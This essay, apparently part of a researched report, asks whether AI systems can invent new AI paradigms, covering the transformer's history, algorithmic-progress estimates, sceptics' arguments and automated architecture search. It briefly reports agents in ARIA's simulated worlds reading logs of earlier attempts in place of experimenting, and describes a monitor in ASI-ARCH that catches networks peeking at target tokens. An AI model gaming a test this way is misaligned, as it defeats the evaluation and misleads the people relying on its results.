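*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed recurrence from a full translation system and relied on attention to connect the words. Information no longer had to pass through a long chain of steps, as it does in a recurrent network.

The drawback of self-attention is that it compares every token with every other. If a text has n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the work in a self-attention layer grows as n²·d, compared with n·d² for a recurrent layer. With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-token text. However, graphics chips can do thousands of multiplications at once. Attention uses this capacity well, while a recurrent network leaves most of it idle because each step depends on the previous one.

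ByteNet, from 2016, had also dropped recurrence to make better use of graphics chips, as had a system that Gehring and colleagues published a month before the transformer. Both replaced recurrence with convolution, which connects only nearby words in a single layer, so linking distant words takes more operations. The transformer's fairly narrow advance was therefore to use attention, without recurrence or convolution, for a large and difficult task.

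Making the transformer work required some smaller inventions. "Attention Is All You Need" credits two of them to Noam Shazeer: running several attention heads side by side, and dividing the attention scores by the square root of the length of the query and key lists. With lists of 64 random numbers, scores typically vary by about 8 in either direction, and the softmax function then gives almost all the attention to one token. The gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls. Dividing by √64 = 8 keeps the scores in a reasonable range.

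The larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, about two points above the previous record. The smaller one also beat every earlier system after training for 12 hours on eight chips, with less than a twentieth of the computation used to train the previous record holder.

### How the team got there

Around 2014, Uszkoreit began to think that self-attention could replace recurrent networks, and he expected it to be faster because it suited parallel chips. After the 2016 paper, his co-authors preferred to use their small model in Google's products. His father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted the plan to replace recurrent networks. Uszkoreit kept arguing for it until he persuaded two colleagues, Illia Polosukhin and Ashish Vaswani, to try it.

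The Transformer team's first translation models did no better than LSTMs. Then Noam Shazeer overheard members of the team talking in an office, joined them, and rewrote the code his own way, and the results improved sharply. In the weeks before the conference deadline, the team removed and replaced parts in every combination they could think of. Aidan Gomez, then an intern, describes the final design as the product of very fast trial and error. "Attention Is All You Need" reports some of these trials. The BLEU score was 0.9 lower with one attention head than with eight, and 0.4 lower with 32.

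One can read this as evidence that breakthroughs come from recombining known parts and testing the results, which machines can do. The parts were all in the literature, the experiments were short, and each could be scored automatically with BLEU. One can also argue that the human contribution was essential, because Uszkoreit pursued the idea in the earlier years without much evidence for it. An automated search that kept only the designs that beat an LSTM would have discarded the team's first models. Even Bahdanau, who invented this form of attention, says he did not foresee that it could be a network's core operation.

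The final stage looks like something a machine could do. The earlier stage is harder to judge, since people tell this story only because the idea worked. Other researchers surely pushed unpopular designs just as stubbornly and failed, so we can't tell from this case how much of Uszkoreit's success was research taste and how much was luck. He could also state his reasons in advance, namely shorter paths between words and better use of the chips. An AI could produce an argument like that, but it would also produce many others that sounded just as good, and somebody would have to decide which ones deserved months of work. However, a system that could try a hundred of them would need less taste than a person who can try only one.

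### Ideas that came too early

A close relative of attention had existed since 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that sets the weights of a second network while it reads a sequence. In modern terms, it produces a key k and a value v for each item and adds their product v·kᵀ to a table of weights W. When a query q arrives later, the second network computes

W·q = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q)

Each stored value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. This is attention without the softmax, and researchers proved the equivalence in 2021. But Turing Post notes that Schmidhuber did not make the method work in practice, and Bahdanau says his group arrived at attention independently. Bahdanau thinks attention was bound to appear once graphics chips were fast enough.

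Researchers had known about backpropagation since at least 1986 and about convolutional networks since the late 1980s, but most computer vision specialists still preferred hand-designed features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had made several useful improvements, but they also had more than a million labelled photographs and two video-game graphics chips, which nobody had in 1986.

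Someone may already have published the central idea of the next paradigm and given up on it. If so, AI agents could find it by going through old papers and retesting the ideas on modern hardware, instead of having to invent it. But the literature also contains thousands of ideas that failed because they were bad, and an inexpensive test may not be enough to distinguish them from the good ones.

### How much computing power the transformer saved

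Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same loss as an old one. If it needs a tenth as much, the gain is tenfold. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which ideas had produced this gain.

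Researchers first took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, such as the optimiser, the position encoding or the type of normalisation. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the move from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

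Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with computing power C:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however good the model was. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest shrinks as computing power grows, and it came out at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs computing power proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. When the transformer's computing power grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match it, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

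A likely reason the exponents differ is that an LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a summary of fixed size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. In contrast, changing several components of a modern transformer back to older versions left the exponent almost the same, at 0.089, so those refinements made since 2017 save about the same proportion at any scale.

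The second change whose value grows with scale corrected a rule for spending computing power. A developer with a bigger budget can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of each. Under the rule that Kaplan's group published in 2020, a developer with 100 times the computing power should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In its 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model, a DeepMind team found that both should grow about equally, roughly tenfold in this example. The old rule did little harm to small models, but the imbalance it caused grew with the budget.

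Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which they took from the trend among notable models in 2023. The largest models used more. Because gains multiply, they calculated each share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
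| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The exact figures are uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The study may also have underrated LSTMs, because nobody has spent years tuning large ones, as the field has done with transformers. Still, the first two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation the researchers tried.

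### Data and other sources of progress

Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, finds the idea of scale-dependent gains persuasive but objects that the study extends its LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude. He is equally critical of his own earlier work, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1 times to 300 times. Ho's best guess is about 10 times, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50 times.

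A gain of tenfold a year would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the differences between the two architectures can explain that, and thinks better data must account for a lot of it. He credits the argument to Beren Millidge, whose essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) relies mostly on experience in the field. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power used to train that model.

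Patel and Han's experiment supports the same conclusion, since better data saved more computing power than better model recipes. But they warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many refinements stop a large training run from breaking down or running out of memory, and a test on tiny models doesn't measure that benefit.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the transformer have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. He tests his view on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8.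 He chose these factors so that they multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

Byrnes also explains how a single idea can look like steady progress. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only added computing power. Since transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, a statistical study would still have found that algorithms improved every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but gains nothing after an initial factor of two when compared with a slightly simpler transformer.

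These figures leave out most of what happens after pretraining. Byrnes treats reinforcement learning and long written reasoning separately because he thinks efficiency doesn't really capture them. A commenter on an earlier version of his essay objected that their effect can be measured, because a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. Ho and a co-author have estimated that the first reasoning models were worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That would make reasoning a bigger advance than the Chinchilla correction, and it needed no new architecture.

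This history partly supports the sceptics. An AI that could only refine existing designs would not have invented the transformer, which was probably the most valuable single idea of the period. But it could still have made progress after 2017, because most of the gains since then have come from applying more computing power, better data and new kinds of training to the same basic architecture.

It also suggests that having an idea for an architecture may take fewer resources than testing it. The transformer looks like a good improvement in a small experiment, but only a large one shows how big the improvement is. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs might do worse than current ones at small scale and better at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones. AI agents that propose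 thousands of architectures would face the same problem, and most of their proposals would never get a large test.

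## Why might current AI systems be unable to make such a leap?

AI agents can propose thousands of architectures, but sceptics doubt that any would amount to a new paradigm, because they think current systems can only rearrange or extend what people already know. How much this limit would matter depends on how large an advance can come from rearranging known ideas, which is largely how the transformer came about.

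### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as the Transformer team did with attention, residual connections and layer normalisation. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", the range of possibilities that a field's rules and habits allow, as the team did when it tried 1, 8 and 32 attention heads. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were inconceivable before. Deep learning did this to translation when it replaced hand-written grammar rules with training.

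*On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, credits agents built on language models with the first two kinds of creativity but not the third, transformation, which it describes as altering or dropping one of the dimensions that define a field. The transformer arguably fits that description, since most sequence models were recurrent and the team removed the recurrence. Yet removing a part and measuring the effect is one of the most mechanical things an engineer does. A program could also negate each axiom of Euclidean geometry in turn, and one of the results would be non-Euclidean geometry. The hard part is knowing which of many possible changes deserves years of work, so the dispute over whether AI systems can transform a field is largely about whether they have that judgement.

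Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, described the same contrast across a whole field in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In normal science, researchers share a paradigm that settles which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and they solve puzzles within it. Most work on language models since 2017 fits this description. Researchers usually patch the paradigm to accommodate anomalies, Kuhn's term for results that resist explanation. If anomalies accumulate, some researchers try a different framework, and a revolution occurs when the field adopts it.

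Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* illustrates this with the ether, which physicists once thought carried light waves. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether in his theory by proposing that objects shorten in their direction of travel by just enough to make this motion undetectable in the experiment. In 1905, Albert Einstein's special relativity offered a different framework. Computer vision went through a similar change after the 2012 ImageNet contest, when most specialists stopped designing features by hand.

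A paradigm-level breakthrough in AI would be a revolution in Kuhn's sense and a transformation in Boden's. There are five main arguments that current systems cannot produce one.

### Staying close to the training data

The most familiar argument is that neural networks work well on inputs that fall between their training examples, but badly on inputs beyond them. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition a calculator is not intelligent, because it cannot acquire new skills. Budd and Scarfe (2026) build on this definition in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*. They think a system needs creativity when it meets a problem that nobody anticipated, and that today's networks lack it. One of their examples is an image classifier that confidently labels a panda a gibbon after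 someone adds noise too faint for people to see.

The planetary-orbit experiment from 2025 is better evidence because it concerns a scientific law. All the simulated solar systems obeyed Newton's law, but according to Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, the model came up with a different law of gravity for each, and each law had its own errors (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. He takes these three kinds of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Induction is inferring a rule from many cases, such as concluding from many failed training runs that runs fail when the learning rate is too high. Deduction is applying that rule to predict that a particular run will fail. Abduction is proposing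 an explanation for a surprising fact.

That is too strong, because a language model performs a modest kind of abduction whenever it reads an error message and guesses the cause. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a more demanding kind, creative abduction, in which the explanatory law is itself new. Zahavy's example is of this kind. Einstein imagined a person in a lift and realised that gravity and acceleration would feel the same from inside, which became a starting point for general relativity, his theory of gravity. Zahavy thinks a model trained on text could derive the theory's consequences but could not arrive at its premises, because it has no sensory experience.

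"Interpolation" is a slippery word, however. In the strict mathematical sense, a point x interpolates the training data if it is a weighted average of training points:

x = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, new examples are almost never weighted averages of the training examples, which is the condition for interpolation. By this definition, a network that recognises a new photograph is extrapolating. Sceptics who say models cannot extrapolate usually mean, more loosely, that models only produce more of the kinds of things they have seen. But a system can produce things very unlike its examples by combining familiar steps, as programmers do with a small set of instructions.

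Training can also take a system beyond imitation. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its famous move 37, which it estimated a human player would have chosen about once in 10,000 times. It had learned first from human games and then from playing against itself. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow for this, saying that agents follow the patterns of human language unless further training has pushed them away from those patterns. Current language models get a great deal of this further training.

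The argument is also weaker for architectures than for physics. The transformer largely recombined published components, and its inventors did not need to imagine how anything feels. They worked with equations, code and test scores, which language models handle routinely.

### Obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, writes in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that he was an excellent student who could predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student, he discovered that he was a mediocre researcher, because he could invent little that was not already in a book and found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are making the same kind of student, because they test models on difficult questions with known answers and train assistants to be helpful and compliant.

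Wolf was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. In his view, real breakthroughs come from people who ask whether everyone else is wrong, such as Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre against the teaching of his day. He was not impressed by move 37, because the rules of Go already defined the problem. He suggested that an Einstein-level achievement would be to invent a game as good as Go.

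AI models are compliant largely because of choices that developers make in the later stages of training. Developers could instead reward a model for challenging its instructions or defending unpopular hypotheses, and anyone can ask an existing model to list a field's assumptions and deny them one by one. Models have also been trained on plenty of internet text by people who say that all the experts are wrong, but most of those people are mistaken. Being right when the experts are wrong is a rare ability, and training a model to disagree more often wouldn't give it that ability.

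Wolf's examples also contradict accepted knowledge less than he suggests. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a Sun-centred system some 1,800 years before Copernicus, and Copernicus cited ancient authors who thought the Earth moved. In another of Wolf's examples, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier saw that CRISPR, a known bacterial immune system, could be used to edit genes. This is closer to Boden's combinational creativity than to a rejection of accepted knowledge.

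Wolf's remark that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date, since an OpenAI model used ideas from existing mathematics to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. But the conjecture was already famous, so the model didn't have to decide whether the question was worth asking. The result therefore weakens Wolf's point about obedience more than his point about questions. Companies mostly give their models questions, and have had less reason to train them to find good ones.

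### Nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning might seem to be the way to teach a model to find them. The model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a simple version, attempt i changes the weights θ in proportion to

(Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ log π(i)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for the attempt, R̄ is the average reward, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. If every attempt earns zero, Rᵢ − R̄ is also zero and the model learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model would have an idea once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts give it only a 0.1% chance of getting a reward it can learn from.

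A new framework may bring no reward for years. 冷眸 (2026) summarises Zahavy's version of this argument in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. When Einstein began work on general relativity, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly, and astronomers blamed the tiny remaining error on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, adds that great scientists have often relied on convictions that the data did not support. Michael Faraday, for example, expected separate forces to have an underlying unity because he believed God had made nature orderly.

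Einstein had more to go on than this account suggests, because Newton's theory conflicted with special relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A physicist can see such a conflict without any new measurement, and a theory that resolves it has some support before anyone tests it. The small error also helped Einstein check his theory. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the other planets' pull could explain, and in November 1915 he found that his new equations gave the right figure.

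Developers could reward progress of this kind. Mullainathan suggests, according to 张, that researchers should judge an AI system's theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as by how well they predict. A model trained heavily on these scores would probably learn to exploit their flaws. But human scientists manage with imperfect guides too. Faraday's belief in unity was a rule of thumb that happened to work, while other people held equally sincere ones that led nowhere. A model can learn many such rules from books and try them all.

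New architectures also tend to get a reward much sooner than new physics does. Someone can code one in an afternoon, train a small version overnight and compare its loss with a transformer's. The argument applies more strongly to a paradigm that would change how success is measured. For example, a network that keeps learning from its work for a year after release might show no advantage on a test of how well it predicts ordinary text. Someone who wanted that ability would first have to build a test that could detect it, and running that test could take a year.

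### Better ideas that look worse at first

Even when there is a score, improving it can lead a search away from the solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm copied the more successful networks with random changes. In the ordinary version of the experiment, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the exit. But the maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it. Robots that set off along the real route died out because they scored worse than those that went into the dead ends. In the harder of two mazes, only 3 of 40 runs with this score produced a robot that reached the exit.

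Lehman and Stanley called such an objective deceptive. They then ran the experiment without it and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new. A robot's novelty was its average distance from the k nearest places where other robots had finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is where the robot finished, and μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest places where other robots finished. Once several robots had finished in a dead end, finishing there brought little reward, so the population spread into the rest of the maze. This method, novelty search, found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, although its reward did not depend on where the exit was.

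Stanley thinks most ambitious goals are deceptive, because the stepping stones to them don't resemble them. Budd and Scarfe give the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. New scientific frameworks often face the same difficulty. Copernicus's system was at first no more accurate overall than the Earth-centred one it replaced, and Kuhn observed that scientists who adopt a new paradigm early have to do so partly on faith. The first transformers had to compete with LSTMs that researchers had been tuning for years.

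This is a good argument against a search that keeps only immediate improvements, but novelty search is also a computer program, and it succeeded where the greedy program failed. A developer can also give an unfamiliar design a fixed budget for improvement before comparing it with the current design, or keep several lines of research going at once. Human organisations often fail to do this. Uszkoreit's colleagues preferred to put their small attention model into products, and companies that compete on benchmark rankings have similar reasons to prefer safe gains.

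Still, the maze is a favorable test for novelty search because two numbers describe where a robot finishes, which limits how many new places it can reach. There is no such limit on useless new architectures. Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed part of this problem in 2024 with a formal definition of open-endedness, which Budd and Scarfe describe. An open-ended system must produce things that keep surprising an observer but become more predictable as the observer studies more of them. Television static fails the second condition because watching it doesn't help anyone predict it, but many pointless designs would meet both conditions.

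The system therefore needs a way to judge what is interesting. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed using a language model for this, because its training text contains many human opinions about what is interesting. They used a language model to choose tasks for game-playing agents, and the agents learned more than when they practised random tasks. The approach may be less useful for finding a new paradigm, because opinions in the existing literature largely come from the old paradigm. In 2010, a model trained on the computer vision literature would probably have rated hand-designed features as more interesting than neural networks.

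### Starting afresh every time

Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, and his failed attempts changed what he looked for. An AI agent's failed experiments don't change its weights, which is the limitation Tworek and Anil want to remove. Demis Hassabis calls this a "goldfish brain", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In an interview that CMSWire published, he described learning as "almost a defining feature" of AGI and said his company was working hard on the problem.

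The main worry about invention is that current AI systems may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are promising. People acquire it by making predictions about experiments and finding out that they were wrong, and much of it never gets into print. Papers report the designs that worked, so a model that learns from papers sees few of the hundreds of attempts that came before. If the model also cannot retain what it learns from its own attempts, it may never develop good taste.

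But lasting learning does not have to happen in one mind. The idea of attention passed from Bahdanau's group to Parikh and colleagues and then to the Transformer team, mostly through published papers, and no one person worked on it from beginning to end. AI agents can record every failure, and a model retrained on those records every few months could learn from thousands of agents' experiments, whereas a new doctoral student has to acquire most of an adviser's taste by working alongside them.

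How well this works will depend on the kind of experience. A model could learn from millions of small experiments, but there are few large training runs, and these determine which architectures succeed at scale. An agent may also lose a half-formed idea between sessions if it cannot yet put the idea into words. Nobody knows how much of invention depends on such ideas, although scientists' accounts of their own work suggest they are common.

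### Can a machine originate anything?

All five arguments are about how people build and train AI systems today. Zahavy, for instance, thinks world models that simulate physics realistically could supply what language models lack. A more radical claim is that human creativity is irreplaceable and no machine could ever originate an idea. People often move from one claim to the other, but evidence of current models' weaknesses cannot establish the radical one.

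The classic objection to machine invention is from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. She wrote that the machine could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, and that it is a mistake to suppose people see all the consequences of their instructions at once. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from what others had taught them. He went on to propose a machine that would learn, and said its teacher would often not know quite what was going on inside it.

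Modern neural networks fit that proposal well. Engineers order a network to reduce its loss, but they usually can't say in advance what it will learn. For example, nobody knew how to order AlphaGo to play move 37. If the engineers deserve credit for that move because they designed the training, then by the same reasoning Einstein's teachers deserve some credit for relativity.

A more careful version of the claim concerns what happens inside the system. The psychologist Mark Runco accepts that AI has produced original and effective work, but in two 2023 essays he called it "pseudo-creativity" because the systems do not find their own problems, have no motivation of their own and express no experience of the world. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish a functionalist approach, which judges creativity by the output, from an ontological approach, which also considers the process, the person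 and the social setting. They find current agents clearly lacking by the ontological standard.

Budd and Scarfe answer Runco with a comparison from the physicist Richard Feynman. An aeroplane flies by a completely different process from an albatross, but nobody calls it pseudo-flying. They add that the processes inside current AI systems do fail in ways that a better process would not.

An AI system affects the speed of AI progress through its output. If it designs an architecture that learns ten times faster, companies will use it, whether or not the system wanted anything or expressed itself. The inner process matters only because it helps predict the output. A system without curiosity may overlook problems that a curious person would notice, but only experiments can show whether it does.

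### The Einstein test

According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it AGI. In another version, the cut-off is 1901 and the target is special relativity. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) predicts that a model would notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of light but would try to resolve it within the old framework, as Lorentz did. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs on its own.

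Several groups have since trained language models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one only on text from before 1900. According to 张, he gave the model descriptions of experiments that 19th-century physics could not explain, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. One of the experiments was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make each one faster, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. Often it just imitated the style of old physics books.

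Hla then tried to train the ability directly. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes reinforcement learning on observations that contradict the physics of the time, in which the model has to explain why its old theories fail. This may well improve its answers, but it also solves part of the problem for the model, because Hla knew which observations would lead to new physics. A physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from a large number of unexplained results, most of which turned out to be errors or minor complications.

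The largest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, showed it a few examples of Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years after its cut-off, and asked it to write new programs. In one task, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and had to write the decoding function. It correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign. With 100 tries at each problem, it solved only simple ones, by writing one-line programs or making small changes to the examples. Performance improved slowly with model size.

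It is hard to keep modern information out of these experiments. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War because their filters missed some later text. They also used present-day Claude models to help train it for conversation, which may have passed on modern habits. Old text is also poor training data because scanning software makes many mistakes. A model trained on the software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

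As a result, the historical models are weak even on their own period. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them by bits per byte, a form of loss (lower is better) that works across models with different tokens. Hla's basic model scores 1.46 on text from before its cut-off and 2.04 on later text, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small modern model from Meta, scores 0.86 and 1.21. Hla's model was trained on 22 billion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, nearly 700 times as many. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Nobody would expect a model at that level to do original physics, whatever its cut-off.

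A failure on the Einstein test is currently weak evidence about frontier models, but a success would be very strong evidence against the sceptics if no later physics had leaked into the training data. The test is also extremely hard. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, including many who made important discoveries.

Other tests avoid the shortage of old text. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, though a model may still recognise the answer. The British research agency ARIA (2026) puts agents in simulated worlds, where they must work out hidden rules by experiment. Agents cannot recall an invented world's rules from their training data, but in early runs some found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read those instead of experimenting.

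For AI architectures, one could train a model only on text from before 2017 and ask it to design a better translation system. Far more text exists from before 2017 than from before 1911, and most of it was digital from the start. The model would know about nearly all the transformer's components, and anyone could code and score its proposals within days. This would test whether AI could have invented the transformer, a smaller leap than relativity but much closer to the kind Altman is betting on.

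## What have automated searches for architectures found?

A model trained only on pre-2017 text could at best reinvent an existing design. Researchers have put far more work into programs that search for designs better than today's. The early programs chose from a list of parts written by people, while the newer ones use language models to write the network's code. The results of these searches are the most direct evidence of how much AI can change AI architectures.

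### Choosing from a menu

In classical neural architecture search, people supply a list of parts, a rule for choosing which combination to try next, and a way to score each network. Suppose a network has eight positions, and each can hold one of seven parts, such as a small convolution, an operation that merges neighbouring values, or a direct connection that leaves its input unchanged. That gives 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, possible networks. The program trains a few of them, scores them on data they have not seen, and uses the scores to pick the next few.

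In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to choose the parts of another. Such searches needed a great deal of computation at first. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) lists two from 2018 and 2019 that took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day. Later methods trained a single large network that contained every option and compared parts of it, which reduced the computation to a few GPU-days or less.

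The method for choosing among candidate architectures often made little difference. DARTS, a popular method from 2018, produced a network with a 2.76% error rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Choosing at random from the same candidates led to an error rate of 2.85%, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from how people had designed the set of candidates.

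Zoph and Le's program designed a new recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network repeats at every step, and it beat the LSTM on a standard language test about seven months before the transformer appeared. But Zoph and Le had limited the program to building recurrent cells, so it could not have dropped recurrence, as the transformer did. A search like this can find a better component, or combination of components, within an architecture that people have already chosen.

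A search that builds models from smaller parts can produce a wider range of architectures. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues had a program assemble models from basic mathematical operations, but *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) notes that this took a prohibitive amount of computing power. Most random combinations of operations learn nothing, and the program had no way to predict which ones were sensible.

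### ASI-ARCH and its 105 designs

A language model does have some idea, because it has read the literature, and it can write any network that a programmer could. In one approach, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made this approach well known in May 2025. It found a faster way to run one of the main calculations in Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. This was valuable engineering, but it didn't change Gemini's architecture, so it doesn't count as any of the four sizes of change.

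A group in Shanghai applied the same kind of loop to architecture itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, a system that looks for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention avoids the steep cost of ordinary attention on long texts by keeping a table S of fixed size, which it updates at each token, much as Schmidhuber's network did in 1991. ASI-ARCH started from a human design called DeltaNet, which updates the table like this:

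Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the key and value of the current token, and βₜ sets the size of the update. Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value that the table already holds for this key. DeltaNet therefore corrects the old value, while simpler versions add the new one to it.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. A language model reads one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and notes on past experiments. It also gets three relevant entries from a library that the researchers condensed from about 100 papers. It explains its idea and writes the code. Another model rejects the idea if it is too close to one that the system has already proposed.
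2. The system trains the new network, with 20 million weights, on up to a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a model reads the error message and repairs it. A monitor stops any run whose loss is suspiciously low, since the network may be looking at the tokens it is supposed to predict.
3. A model compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes down which change probably made the difference.
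4. The system stores the design and the analysis, and after every 50 designs it updates the top 50.

The score that decides who enters the top 50 is

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in benchmark results, and σ compresses large values so that neither term can dominate. J, which makes up a third of the score, is an attempt to automate research taste. It is a language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty.

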